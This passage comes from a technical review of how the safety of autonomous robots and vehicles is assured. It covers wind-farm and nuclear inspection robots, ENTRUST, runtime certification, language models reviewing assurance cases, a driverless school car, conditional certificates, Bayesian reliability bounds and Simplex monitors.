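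Mitchell and colleagues attribute the stop both to the many warnings the robot had collected and to the low-battery fault. Their published rules support the second explanation, because each checks one quantity against a threshold and none counts warnings. An ordinary low-battery alarm could do the same job as the battery rule. The trial therefore shows that the robot could connect a fault to a decision and a display, but did not depend on using the ontology to work out causes.

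This evidence also does not support the claim to handle unknown threats, because the researchers set a threshold for each of the three faults beforehand.

A lost radio connection would be a harder test. At a warning threshold, the robot stops only if the operator agrees. Mitchell and colleagues assumed stable communications, so they did not have to decide how the robot should interpret a missing reply. Unless the software treats silence as agreement, a robot with a hot motor and no radio connection will keep driving until it reaches the fault threshold.

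The Husky's reasoner runs on the robot, so a program that overloads the computer can also delay the rule meant to detect the overload, which would be a common-cause failure. *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) cites a principle from research on dependable systems that fault-handling mechanisms need protection from the faults they handle. The 10-millisecond measurement does not address this problem, because the separate PC did not carry the robot's full workload. A small independent timer could help by stopping the robot whenever the reasoner fails to report on schedule.

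### From one robot to others

Mitchell and colleagues surveyed 17 robotic systems for offshore wind farms or similar places, dating from 2008 to 2021, and found none that could certify its own health. The systems included blade crawlers, drones, underwater vehicles and wheeled robots. The closest to self-certification was a planning system for underwater robots that could analyse, to a limited extent, what each robot was able to do. None of the 17 was stationed permanently offshore, where self-diagnosis would be most useful because nobody is there to inspect the robot between missions.

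The finding describes the robots of 2021 and may not hold for those in use today. Later that year, *A Review* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021) still listed self-certification among the main challenges for the offshore wind industry. It reported that no framework ensured a robot's safety throughout its life, and that engineers would have to design a reliability ontology for each type of robot.

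Some of the work does carry over to other robots. Zaki (2024), in *Coupling Machine Learning with Ontology for Robotics Applications*, based a model of another wheeled robot, the Jackal, on the Husky's. He also tried to add safety knowledge that the earlier ontology lacked, such as the battery's long-term health. No sensor measures this directly, so a learned model has to estimate it from other readings before the ontology can use it.

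For the Jackal, Zaki used faults that are harder to express as a single threshold. The robot drove around a square with sides of 1.6 metres, completing two normal laps before each fault. The five faults were:

- an interruption to the lidar, the laser scanner that the robot uses to find its position;
- an interruption to the motion sensor;
- a drift in the robot's estimate of how far it had travelled;
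- a flat tyre, for which a remote-controlled device pressed the valve open;
- a heavy bag of stone chippings placed in the robot's path, outside the lidar's field of view.

The flat tyre and the bag are physical faults, so they test more of the system than the code-triggered faults in the substation trial. To detect either one, the software has to recognise a pattern across several readings. A five-minute run produced about 200 MB of data in 82 files. Zaki selected three files, covering the drive commands, navigation progress and the robot's estimated position, and used them to train a neural network to tell normal driving from each fault. A person then helped turn the results into rules for the ontology.

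There was one recording for each fault and two of normal driving, one of them with extra weight on the robot. Zaki used 80 per cent of each recording for training and the rest for testing. This makes the test easier than real use, because the network may learn to recognise a fault by peculiarities of that one run, such as a slightly different starting position. A new run with another flat tyre would be a better test.

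Errors in learned rules also carry over into the ontology. Zaki demonstrated the method on a forensic database of 214 glass samples, where the task was to identify the type of glass from its chemistry. He converted a decision tree into ontology rules because people can read decision trees, but the tree had classified only 67 per cent of the samples correctly. Once such a rule is in the ontology, the reasoner treats its conclusions like any others. A modal verb such as "might" could preserve some of the doubt, if the person writing the rule remembers to include it.

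### Healthy hardware and safe behaviour

When the Jackal runs into the bag of stone chippings, its motors, battery and lidar can all be working as specified, but its estimate of its position may now be wrong. A check of the parts could find nothing until the strain began to heat a motor, so better fault detection alone would not solve this problem.

Zaki and colleagues describe their goal as verifying that the robot behaves as specified, and their ontology has a branch for the mission's formal requirements. But all five of their test cases concern the condition of parts. None tests whether the robot kept far enough from a pipe, entered a forbidden area or drove too fast near a person.

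Those questions need information about the surroundings. Zaki and colleagues' 2020 framework included some, because its radar could detect people inside and outside the confined space. To turn a detection into a safety check, engineers also need a requirement, such as a minimum distance from a person, and a rule for what the robot does when someone comes closer. The requirement has to come from the safety case, because a motor's datasheet doesn't cover people's safety around the robot. Any learned parts of the robot's software need their own checks, since physical wear can make what they learned out of date.

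A correct response to a hardware fault can still be unsafe in some locations. The low-battery rule stops the robot wherever it is, and in a narrow passage a stationary Husky could block a technician's way out. Sending it to a recovery area would avoid that, but only if it has enough charge to get there and the route is clear. The battery reading can help determine whether the charge is sufficient, but checking the route requires information about the robot's surroundings.

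## A nuclear inspection robot whose assurance case is kept up to date

The Husky's software refreshed its description of the robot's parts about once a second, but an assurance case usually stays the same until somebody revises it by hand. Several research groups have proposed updating the case when the system changes, with software doing part of the revision. The main example here is a design for a robot that patrols a nuclear store. It builds on earlier proposals to gather some of the certification evidence once the system is running.

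### What can wait until run time

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed writing each step of an assurance case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, a system with design S meets requirement R. Once engineers have written the assumptions in this form, software can check some of them during operation. Rushby also wanted monitors for anomalies, meaning behaviour that did not occur in testing, and for safety properties that engineers derive from a hazard analysis.

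He used airliner incidents to show what such monitors can and cannot do. In 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, responded to essentially random data after a sensor unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart software assumed that at most one would be faulty. A monitor could not simply have checked this assumption, because accelerometer faults are not always detectable.

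In the same year, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one rated healthier could not get its commands to the pumps. The software's low-level requirements were wrong, so checking the software against them would not have revealed the error. Rushby suggests a rule such as "the pumps must run at least once an hour". The rule needs a deadline because a monitor can never detect a breach of "the pumps will eventually run".

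Rushby did not want run-time checks to replace certification before deployment. People still have to decide beforehand which harms count, how much risk is acceptable and why the evidence supports the claims. They also have to choose the response to an alarm, and a bad response can do more harm than the fault. In 1997 the display software of an Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible and triggered a reset. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, and the pilots lost their instrument displays while trying to recover.

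When software works out a repair from a formal model, Rushby expected certifiers to concentrate on the model. They then do not have to test every possible repair, but a mistake in the model affects every repair based on it.

### An underwater vehicle that completes its own argument

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method in which a running system completes its own assurance case. In the first five of its seven stages, engineers model the system, verify the software that will control its adaptation, write as much of the assurance argument as they can, assemble the controller and deploy it. In the last two, which repeat automatically, the system changes its configuration when necessary, and the controller completes the argument for the new configuration.

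Their example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same thing, such as salinity. The vehicle can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It has four requirements:

- **R1:** take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- **R2:** use no more than 120 joules on the sensors every 10 metres.
- **R3:** among the configurations that satisfy R1 and R2, use the one with the lowest cost. In the example this is E + 200/v, where E is the sensors' energy use in joules per 10 metres and v is the speed in metres per second.
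- **R4:** stop if the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

Engineers can prove R4 before deployment because it does not depend on how well the sensors work. The other three depend on the sensors' actual rates, so the argument leaves placeholders for them.

The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres a second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slows to one a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in 3.6 seconds, so it now gets about 18 measurements, of which only about 13 are accurate enough. R1 fails, and the controller responds:

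1. It registers the new rate and updates its model of the sensors.
2. It uses PRISM, the model checker from the wind-farm study, to evaluate 147 configurations: seven combinations of sensors at 21 speeds.
3. It discards those that break R1 or R2 and picks the cheapest of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres a second.
4. It switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, then adjusts the speed.
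5. It puts PRISM's results into the empty places in the argument and stores that version.

Sensor 1 takes five measurements a second at 3 joules each, and sensor 2 takes four at 2.4 joules each. Together they take about 28 measurements over 10 metres, using about 77 joules plus some energy for switching. An auditor can later look up why the vehicle chose this configuration. In a supervised system, an operator could also read the new argument before approving a major change.

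Calinescu and colleagues tested the vehicle only in simulation, and ENTRUST assumes that the requirements and the vehicle's existing software are correct. The example also assumes that each sensor's accuracy at a given speed is known, and its monitor reacts only to changes in the measurement rate. If algae grew over sensor 2 but the sensor kept taking four measurements a second, all of them wrong, nothing would trigger a new analysis, and the stored assurance case would still show that the vehicle meets R1.

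### The robot in the nuclear store

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) aim to keep the assurance argument current through design, operation and later modifications. Their example is a small four-wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must keep out of forbidden zones and end the mission if its battery runs low. They verified models of the robot rather than a physical machine.

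A component called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It has three modes:

| Mode | Radiation | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Below the warning threshold | Drives at full speed |
| Caution | Above the warning threshold | Continues slowly and ignores operator commands |
| Emergency Retrieval | Above the critical threshold | Stops where it is, ignores operator commands and waits for recovery |

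Ignoring the operator prevents an unsafe override, but it also means nobody can drive the robot out of a hot spot by remote control, so someone may have to go in and fetch it. When Abeywickrama and colleagues compare the design with regulators' principles, they describe this mode as an "immediate withdrawal", but in both of their models the robot halts in place. An assurance case that repeated the wrong description would mislead its readers about the safety of the recovery crew.

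The first model uses RoboChart, a notation for describing robot software as state machines. The model checker FDR4 checks it against eight requirements, including visiting the points in order, changing mode correctly and staying in Emergency Retrieval once there. FDR4 confirmed across 209 states that the wrapper is deterministic and never deadlocks, meaning it never reaches a state in which nothing more can happen.

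The rule for changing speed depends on the wrapper being free from deadlock. The rule requires the next event after a radiation reading to be the matching speed command. FDR4 checks this by looking for forbidden sequences of events, so a wrapper that froze after the reading would still pass.

The second model runs in PRISM and adds probabilities. On every move the robot has a 1 per cent chance of entering a forbidden zone. If it arrives safely, the chance that the reading there is safe is 90 per cent, that it reaches the warning level 8 per cent, and that it is critical 2 per cent. Abeywickrama and colleagues list 17 properties for this model, such as the probability of finishing the patrol, the expected number of exposures to high radiation and whether the robot's speed always matches its mode.

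### How the argument is regenerated

Their tool, PRISM2GSN, turns these properties into an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to draw assurance cases as linked claims, reasoning and evidence. When an engineer saves the file of properties, the tool runs PRISM on the robot model and extracts each result, which may be true or false, a probability or an expected value. It then writes a new argument with one overall claim and, for each property, a smaller claim with the formula and PRISM's result attached.

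This removes the errors people make when they copy results by hand, but engineers still have to link FDR4's results themselves. The tool also updates the argument only when the property file is saved, so someone who edits just the robot model has to save the properties again to trigger an update.

Only the design stage has been put into practice:

| Stage | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Design | PRISM checks the model and the tool generates the argument | Demonstrated |
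| Operation | Monitors reopen a claim if an assumption fails or confidence in it falls too low | Described |
| Later changes | Engineers identify the affected claims and renew their evidence | Described |

For example, the evidence for the claim that critical radiation always triggers Emergency Retrieval is PRISM's result for the corresponding formula. After the tool generates the argument, an engineer adds labels by hand. These can specify a monitor, the condition it should watch, a minimum confidence such as 0.95, and the estimated cost of renewing the evidence.

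If the robot then records a critical reading and drives on, the framework's monitor detects the violation, and the claim is labelled "reopened" with the event log attached. Engineers collect the log, any changes to the models and the other reopened claims. An impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. For the invalid and uncertain claims, the engineers plan a new proof, a simulation or a manual review, prioritising by cost and importance to safety. When new evidence closes a claim, its version number goes up.

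Reopening a claim changes the assurance case but does not stop the robot. The framework links monitors to "mitigation actions", but somebody still has to decide which reopened claims should halt a mission.

### A correct argument from a wrong model

The published model is short enough to check by hand, and it shows how a tool can faithfully reproduce a mistake. The formula for the claim about critical radiation is:

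P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)]

F means "at some point", rad = 2 is a critical reading and sw = 2 is Emergency Retrieval, so the formula means that every mission is certain to have critical radiation and Emergency Retrieval at the same time at some point. With four readings at a 2 per cent risk each, at least 92 per cent of missions never have a critical reading, so the formula is false for this model even if the wrapper works perfectly. In a store where critical readings were certain, the formula could be true even if the wrapper missed the first few critical readings.

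The claim needs a different formula, one stating that Emergency Retrieval follows whenever a reading is critical. This formula would also fail, because of an error in the model. The code has separate commands for the robot's next move and the wrapper's reaction, and in this type of model PRISM chooses between available commands with equal probability. After a critical reading, the robot is therefore as likely to drive on as to stop. If it drives on, the next reading usually replaces the critical one, so the wrapper never reacts to it.

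A calculation from the published code shows the effect on the mission:

| Outcome | Published model | If the wrapper always reacted first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finishes the patrol | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| Robot enters a forbidden zone | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Robot makes an emergency stop before finishing | 2.9% | 5.8% |

The error makes the robot appear to perform better, because it drives past half of the critical readings that should have stopped it. PRISM2GSN would copy the 93.2 per cent into the assurance case without any warning. The RoboChart model has its own rule for reacting to radiation, so comparing the two models could expose the error, but the tool does not compare them.

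The battery rule has a different flaw. It never takes effect, because the robot starts with a full charge and uses at most 20 percentage points on each of its four moves. It therefore begins the last move with at least 40 per cent, above the limit of 30, and can finish with 20. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with British regulators, describes a similar nuclear mission in which the charger is outside the inspection room. A robot left with 20 per cent on that mission would have to reach the charger with what remained. This resembles the mistake with the wind-farm drone, whose reserve did not always cover the flight home.

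### Thresholds that go out of date

A correctly calculated threshold can also become wrong later. Suppose engineers set the critical threshold so that a robot that breaks down in radiation just below it will survive the hour a crew takes to retrieve the robot. If the site then loses its night shift, recovery can take a day, and the same radiation level delivers 24 times the dose. The threshold is now far too high, but a monitor that checks only radiation will not reopen the claim, because no reading has crossed the threshold.

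A monitor could track the recovery time instead, but only if someone had listed it as an assumption. The regulators' workshop concluded that an assurance case should explicitly state its assumptions about the system and its surroundings. One assumption in the workshop's nuclear example is that radiation levels in the room remain stable once the robot is deployed.

Some changes of this kind show up only over many missions. At the 8 per cent rate in the PRISM model, 100 readings from 25 full patrols should include about eight warnings. Sixteen would be a strong sign that the rate had changed, since there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing that many at the old rate. If the wrapper handled each warning correctly, a monitor that checks single events would find nothing wrong. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose confidence monitors that could count warnings across missions, but leave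 them to future work.

These problems remain open. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) also want specifications to change along with the system and its surroundings. They list "abstraction fidelity", how well a simplified model represents the real thing, among the remaining challenges. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) compares several case studies and lists acceptable assurance for autonomy in nuclear settings as an open problem.

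### People who repeat the assessment

Another approach, dynamic certification, leaves the reassessment to people. Engineers and regulators keep a list of a system's permitted uses and settings, which they extend or shorten as evidence comes in. They might at first allow the nuclear robot to patrol only low-radiation rooms, with a recovery crew on call. Testing starts with models and laboratory work, moves on to supervised trials in deliberately difficult conditions, and continues during monitored use. An unexpected result at any point can send the system back to an earlier stage.

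Levy (2026), in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*, compares this with clinical trials, which start with a few patients and expand as evidence accumulates. His article, published by the University of Texas at Austin in February, announces a project on dynamic certification by researchers at six universities. They plan to study how to record what designers, operators and users expect of safety, how to verify systems that learn, and how safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions. Their test cases include firefighting on ships and dealing with underwater mines. The project is at an early stage and does not propose a tool or standard.

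People can ask questions that nobody wrote into the argument. A regulator visiting the nuclear store might ask how long a recovery takes now and discover that the threshold is out of date. But such visits are occasional, and a system like ENTRUST can reconfigure itself several times in one mission, so it makes sense for software to renew the calculations and for people to check the models and assumptions behind them.

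That still leaves people with a lot to read. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing.

### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, which covered a driverless car's prediction software, a lane management system, a pain-relief pump and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case on four criteria, such as whether the evidence supports the main claim and whether the argument has structural errors. The models repeated the review for each criterion five times with each of three styles of instruction, producing 960 reviews in total.

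A human assessor scored the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. Step-by-step guidance and a worked example improved the models' average scores from between 2.92 and 3.59 to between 1.95 and 2.53. DeepSeek-R1 did best with this guidance.

The models also rated the assurance cases themselves, mostly as middling, but they hardly agreed on which ones were better. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer could therefore get a quite different rating by switching models.

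The pump's safety case, for example, had two claims labelled G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Only the first lacked evidence. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified this, but Gemini flagged both. All four models sometimes missed claims that had no support, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed.

These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the error rates are probably out of date. A conventional program is a better tool than a language model for some of the errors. For example, a claim without evidence is a box with nothing attached to it, so a short program can find every one.

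Missing information is harder to fix. The models often flagged evidence as inadequate because it was in documents that Yu and colleagues did not have. A stronger model given the same pages would have the same gap. In the nuclear store, a reviewer with only the generated argument would see a 93.2 per cent chance of success, supported by a PRISM result. The reviewer would need the PRISM model's code to find the error, and someone would have to ask the recovery crew to learn that the threshold was outdated.

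## A family car that must stay dependable for a year

The nuclear robot's model covered a single patrol with four stops. Campean and colleagues' example is a much longer job, in which a family buys a driverless car to take the children to school. The parents need it to drive safely and arrive on time for the whole school year. They also need to trust it. A strange noise, or a manoeuvre that only looks dangerous, can upset a child even when nothing has gone wrong.

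### Why a year is harder than a crossing

A car driving over a level crossing is a simpler case. The car and the vehicles around it must not break down on the tracks. It can check its own condition and get assurances from the other vehicles just before it crosses, and little will change in the next few seconds. Campean and colleagues think existing methods could handle events this short.

A school year of 190 days has 380 trips. Over that time the tyres wear, grit scratches the camera lenses, winter brings ice and dark mornings, and the manufacturer changes the software, so by March the car is partly different from the one checked in September. Small risks also add up. If the car has a 99.9 per cent chance of completing each trip properly, its chance of completing all 380 properly is 0.999³⁸⁰, or about 68 per cent.

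Safety and punctuality can conflict too. A car that will not leave home whenever a sensor reading looks doubtful may be very safe, but it will often make the children late. Campean and colleagues report that industry increasingly recognizes this trade-off as critical to automated driving.

### Resilience by design and by reaction

Resilience here means the ability to keep doing the required job through faults and disturbances. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) divides it into two kinds. Resilience by design is what engineers build in beforehand so that a system withstands a large set of quantifiable disturbances. Resilience by reaction is the ability to recover quickly after a disturbance causes a failure. The disturbances include ageing parts, software bugs, deliberate attacks and unexpected inputs. An output that arrives too late, such as a delayed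 brake command, also counts as a failure.

In the school car, fitting a radar to back up the camera is resilience by design, while slowing down and relying on the radar after the camera fails is resilience by reaction. The two overlap, because the car can only react this way if it already has the radar.

Campean and colleagues combine both in what they call a digital resilience assurance model. At the design stage, engineers break the mission down into tasks, then identify the functions each task needs and the parts that provide them. For the school run, a task might be stopping at a crossing, which requires the car to detect people and brake. The engineers analyse how well each function holds up as parts wear and conditions vary, and identify the smallest set of sensor data needed to determine the car's condition.

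Once the car has its mission, it issues a set of digital certificates based on its present condition, how it predicts that condition will change during the mission, and the range of driving conditions it is likely to encounter. It then monitors all three and alerts the family if what it can certify changes. In November, for example, it might certify the trips until Christmas but not those in January unless somebody replaces the brake pads.

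Machine-learning software looks for patterns in the data. It might find an unlisted link between two parts, or a condition that the original analysis described badly. The findings can change how the car drives and are also sent to the engineers for the next version.

All of this is a conceptual model. Campean and colleagues did not build the certificates or try them on a car, and they leave validation and case studies to later work. The learned software may also revise the range of conditions that the analysis assumes, and this would need particular care. If the software widened that range without anyone's approval, the car would in effect be recertifying itself, which Fisher and colleagues do not expect a system to do. It would be safer for the software to propose such a change and for people to decide whether to accept it.

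### When sound parts make an unsafe car

Campean and colleagues' main technical argument is that work on learned driving software has concentrated on uncertainty outside the car and handles uncertainty about the car's own sensors and machinery less well. Engineers monitor the health of parts, but they do not systematically connect the results with the dependability of the driving software.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. The car is travelling at 50 km/h (v = 13.9 metres a second) and takes half a second to react (t = 0.5). The distance it needs to stop is

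d = vt + v² / (2a)

where a is the deceleration. Suppose new brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, and their certificate allows them to wear until the figure is 6. With a new lens, the software recognises a child at 30 metres. The camera's certificate allows this to fall to 22.

| Condition | Recognises a child at | Needs to stop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything new | 30 m | 19 m | 11 m |
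| Worn lens | 22 m | 19 m | 3 m |
| Worn brakes | 30 m | 23 m | 7 m |
| Both worn | 22 m | 23 m | −1 m |

In the last row, both parts are still within their own limits, but the car cannot stop in time.

Engineers could catch this case by setting the two limits together. Learned software makes that harder, because no simple formula describes how a scratch affects recognition. A scratched lens might pass its optical test and still confuse the software, because the training images contained no similar scratches. Braking software trained on drives in new cars may also brake too late in an old one.

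Updates can cause similar trouble. The body and chassis far outlast the sensors and software, so manufacturers keep adding functions to old hardware, often by connecting systems that used to be separate. Advanced navigation, for instance, depends on propulsion, brakes, chassis and body, which independent teams engineered. Campean and colleagues therefore treat a car's continuing evolution as a possible form of degradation, which engineers have to test for and monitor.

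### Certificates with conditions

Another approach is to write the dependencies between parts into their certificates. In *WAP*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021, first published 2015) propose that every component carry a digital dependability identity, a machine-readable assurance case that its maker issues with the product and maintains throughout its life. A carmaker could combine the identities of the brakes and the camera into one for the car, and systems that meet in the field could compare theirs automatically.

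Their first, partial version of the idea is the conditional safety certificate. It offers several guarantees, each holding only under stated conditions. A condition may require a guarantee from another system, or it may be "runtime evidence", a yes-or-no check such as whether the temperature is within a certain range.

Schneider and colleagues use the example of a tractor and a hay baler from different manufacturers. The baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. When a bale is full, the tractor stops so that the baler can eject it, and it must not start moving again by itself. Near houses, where bystanders are more common, protection against this has to meet a higher integrity level than in open country. In simplified form, the baler's certificate might offer:

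- full automation anywhere, if the tractor guarantees the higher level;
- full automation away from houses, if the tractor guarantees the lower level and a satellite position confirms the location;
- restricted operation, with no automatic steering or starting, in all other cases.

When the farmer connects the machines, they exchange guarantees and select the best option whose conditions hold. Safety experts or an independent body have already approved every option, so the machines only determine which one applies. This is self-certification in Fisher and colleagues' narrow sense. It depends on the position check, which must itself be safe. Schneider and colleagues assume that engineers can achieve this.

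The school car could be certified for 50 km/h on condition that it can recognise a child from farther away than its stopping distance. When both parts are worn, the condition fails and the car drops to 30 km/h, at which even the worn brakes can stop it in about 10 metres. This works only if someone has thought of the condition and the car can check it. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that safe components do not automatically make a safe whole, and they left to future work conditions that are uncertain or partly observable, which include the effect of a scratched lens on recognition.

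In *Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations*, Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues (2025) tried conditional certificates on a team of three drones, using both field tests and simulations. Each drone's certificate determined whether the drone could continue, take on extra work, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. A certificate for the whole mission then determined whether the team had to redistribute its tasks.

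One of the inputs is directly relevant to the lens problem. It comes from SafeML, a program that measures how far the current camera images differ statistically from the training images. The drones combined this measure with two other estimates of uncertainty. At high altitude the uncertainty was above 90 per cent, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75 per cent, and the search algorithm reached 99.8 per cent accuracy. An uncertainty of 75 per cent evidently does not mean a 75 per cent chance of error, so engineers would have to determine by testing which values are acceptable.

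In another scenario, one drone's battery overheated 250 seconds into the mission, and its charge fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Without the new software, the drone went back for a replacement. The software allowed it to keep flying and finish at about 510 seconds, which raised its availability from 80 to 91 per cent. The software used SafeDrones, a prototype described by Aslansefat (2022), to estimate the drone's reliability in flight, and let the drone continue as long as its estimated probability of failure stayed below 0.9.

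The 91 per cent figure measures time spent on the mission, although Nikolaou and colleagues present it as an improvement in safety. Keeping a drone in the air when it is more likely than not to fail increases the risk to the drone and to anyone below. Rescuers might accept that risk when a life depends on the search, but a parent driving children to school would not.

### What a clean year can prove

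Parents would probably give more weight to the car's own record than to any of these certificates. Suppose it completes all 380 trips without a failure. Let p be the probability of failure on one trip. If p is the same for every trip, and the outcome of one trip does not affect another, the chance of a clean year is (1 − p)³⁸⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that gives a clean year only a 5 per cent chance:

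(1 − p)³⁸⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / 380 ≈ 3 / 380 ≈ 0.8%

A higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely. But the record is still compatible with a rate of 0.8 per cent. At that rate, the family should expect about three failures a year and would have only a 5 per cent chance of another clean year.

This is the pessimistic end of the range, not a forecast. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally plausible would put the chance of a second clean year at 381/761, or about half. It would take about 58 clean years to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car has at least a 95 per cent chance of a clean year. A fleet of 59 cars could provide that evidence in one year, provided the cars and their routes were alike in every way that affects failure.

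Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, fewer than one per 10⁹ flight hours, is far too low to verify with this method. By the same rule, it would take about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours to support the claim, which is some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand. If each school trip lasts half an hour, the car's year without failures amounts to 190 hours of driving and gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent per hour, roughly 16 million times the aviation target. The evidence for such a target therefore has to come mostly from the design.

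Even the modest bound of 0.8 per cent depends on the two assumptions, and neither fits the school run well. The brakes are more worn in July than in September, and frost that blocks a sensor on Monday may well do so again on Tuesday. If only ten of the school days were icy, the record includes 20 icy trips, and the bound for driving on ice is about 14 per cent. A clean record is also no evidence of what the car would do after a collision, the situation in which a Cruise robotaxi failed in 2023.

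In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Separating the two takes work. For example, if a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to find out whether the alarm was false.

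### Adding what engineers already know

The makers of a new car already have some evidence about how dependable it is, because they have verified parts of it and tested it in simulation. Bayesian inference can combine this prior evidence with the driving record, but it normally needs a full probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Few people could justify a particular distribution, and when failures are rare, the details of an arbitrary one can dominate the result.

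Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference instead. Their co-authors Robu and Flynn had called for self-certifying robots two years earlier. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". The method then uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

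With no failures in n miles, the worst case puts all the confidence θ at exactly ε and all the doubt just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is no higher than p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a driverless car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, who had about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The engineering goal ε was a hundred times lower. They calculated the fatality-free miles needed for 95 per cent confidence:

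| Method | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the required driving by three-quarters, while weak evidence requires more driving than the classical test. On the school run, 90 per cent prior confidence in a very low failure rate would reduce the bound from 0.8 to about 0.2 per cent per trip. This improvement comes entirely from the prior, so it depends on how well the 90 per cent is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could include a simple safety subsystem, without learned software, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. With this evidence, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε.

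### After an update

If the manufacturer replaced the driving software halfway through the school year, the new version would have completed only 190 trips by July, and its bound would be 1.6 per cent. With monthly updates over ten months, each version would complete about 38 trips and have a bound of nearly 8 per cent.

To carry the old record over, an assessor has to judge how likely it is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated what this judgement is worth when the old version has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, just enough to support the claim about human drivers:

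| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One per cent of doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did starting from zero, because the old version had strong prior evidence, whereas the assessor knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The assessor can reuse the old version's design evidence if it also applies to the new one, but somebody has to check that the update did not invalidate it.

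A long history of improvement does not show that a car will stay dependable either. Zhao and colleagues note that an upward trend can include individual updates that make a car less safe, and a forecast based on the trend will not reflect a bad update until the next failure. They also warn against relying on a fall in how often human safety drivers take over from test cars. Drivers may intervene less because the car has improved, or because they have come to trust it too much.

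A change of season is easier to handle because the car stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has been driven through the winter and will now be driven in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving in their example, so they assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse. On that basis, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. A school year that starts in September goes from easier conditions to harder ones, so the family cannot make the same assumption. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

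Confidence that an update did no harm has to come from simulation, repeated tests and an analysis of what changed, because the mathematics cannot supply it. That analysis can miss changes such as the new links between systems that Campean and colleagues describe. A manufacturer can at least limit the consequences by releasing the update to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe work that ties each stage of such a release to a conservative estimate of the chance of driving without failure for a limited period ahead, so that more cars get the new version only as that version's own record grows.

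## A separate monitor that can take over

The makers of the school car lose some of the evidence they have built up each time they update its driving software. They could avoid much of this loss by leaving this complex main controller uncertified, adding a simple monitor and a simple backup controller, and certifying those two instead. This approach is known as runtime assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the work when that controller changes. They still expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller.

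### The Simplex design

The standard version is the Simplex architecture, associated with the computer scientist Lui Sha. A complex controller normally runs the system, while a decision module monitors it and switches control to a backup controller when necessary. The backup can do less, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe. The decision module can override the complex controller, whereas the monitors in Fisher and colleagues' drone could only alert its agent.

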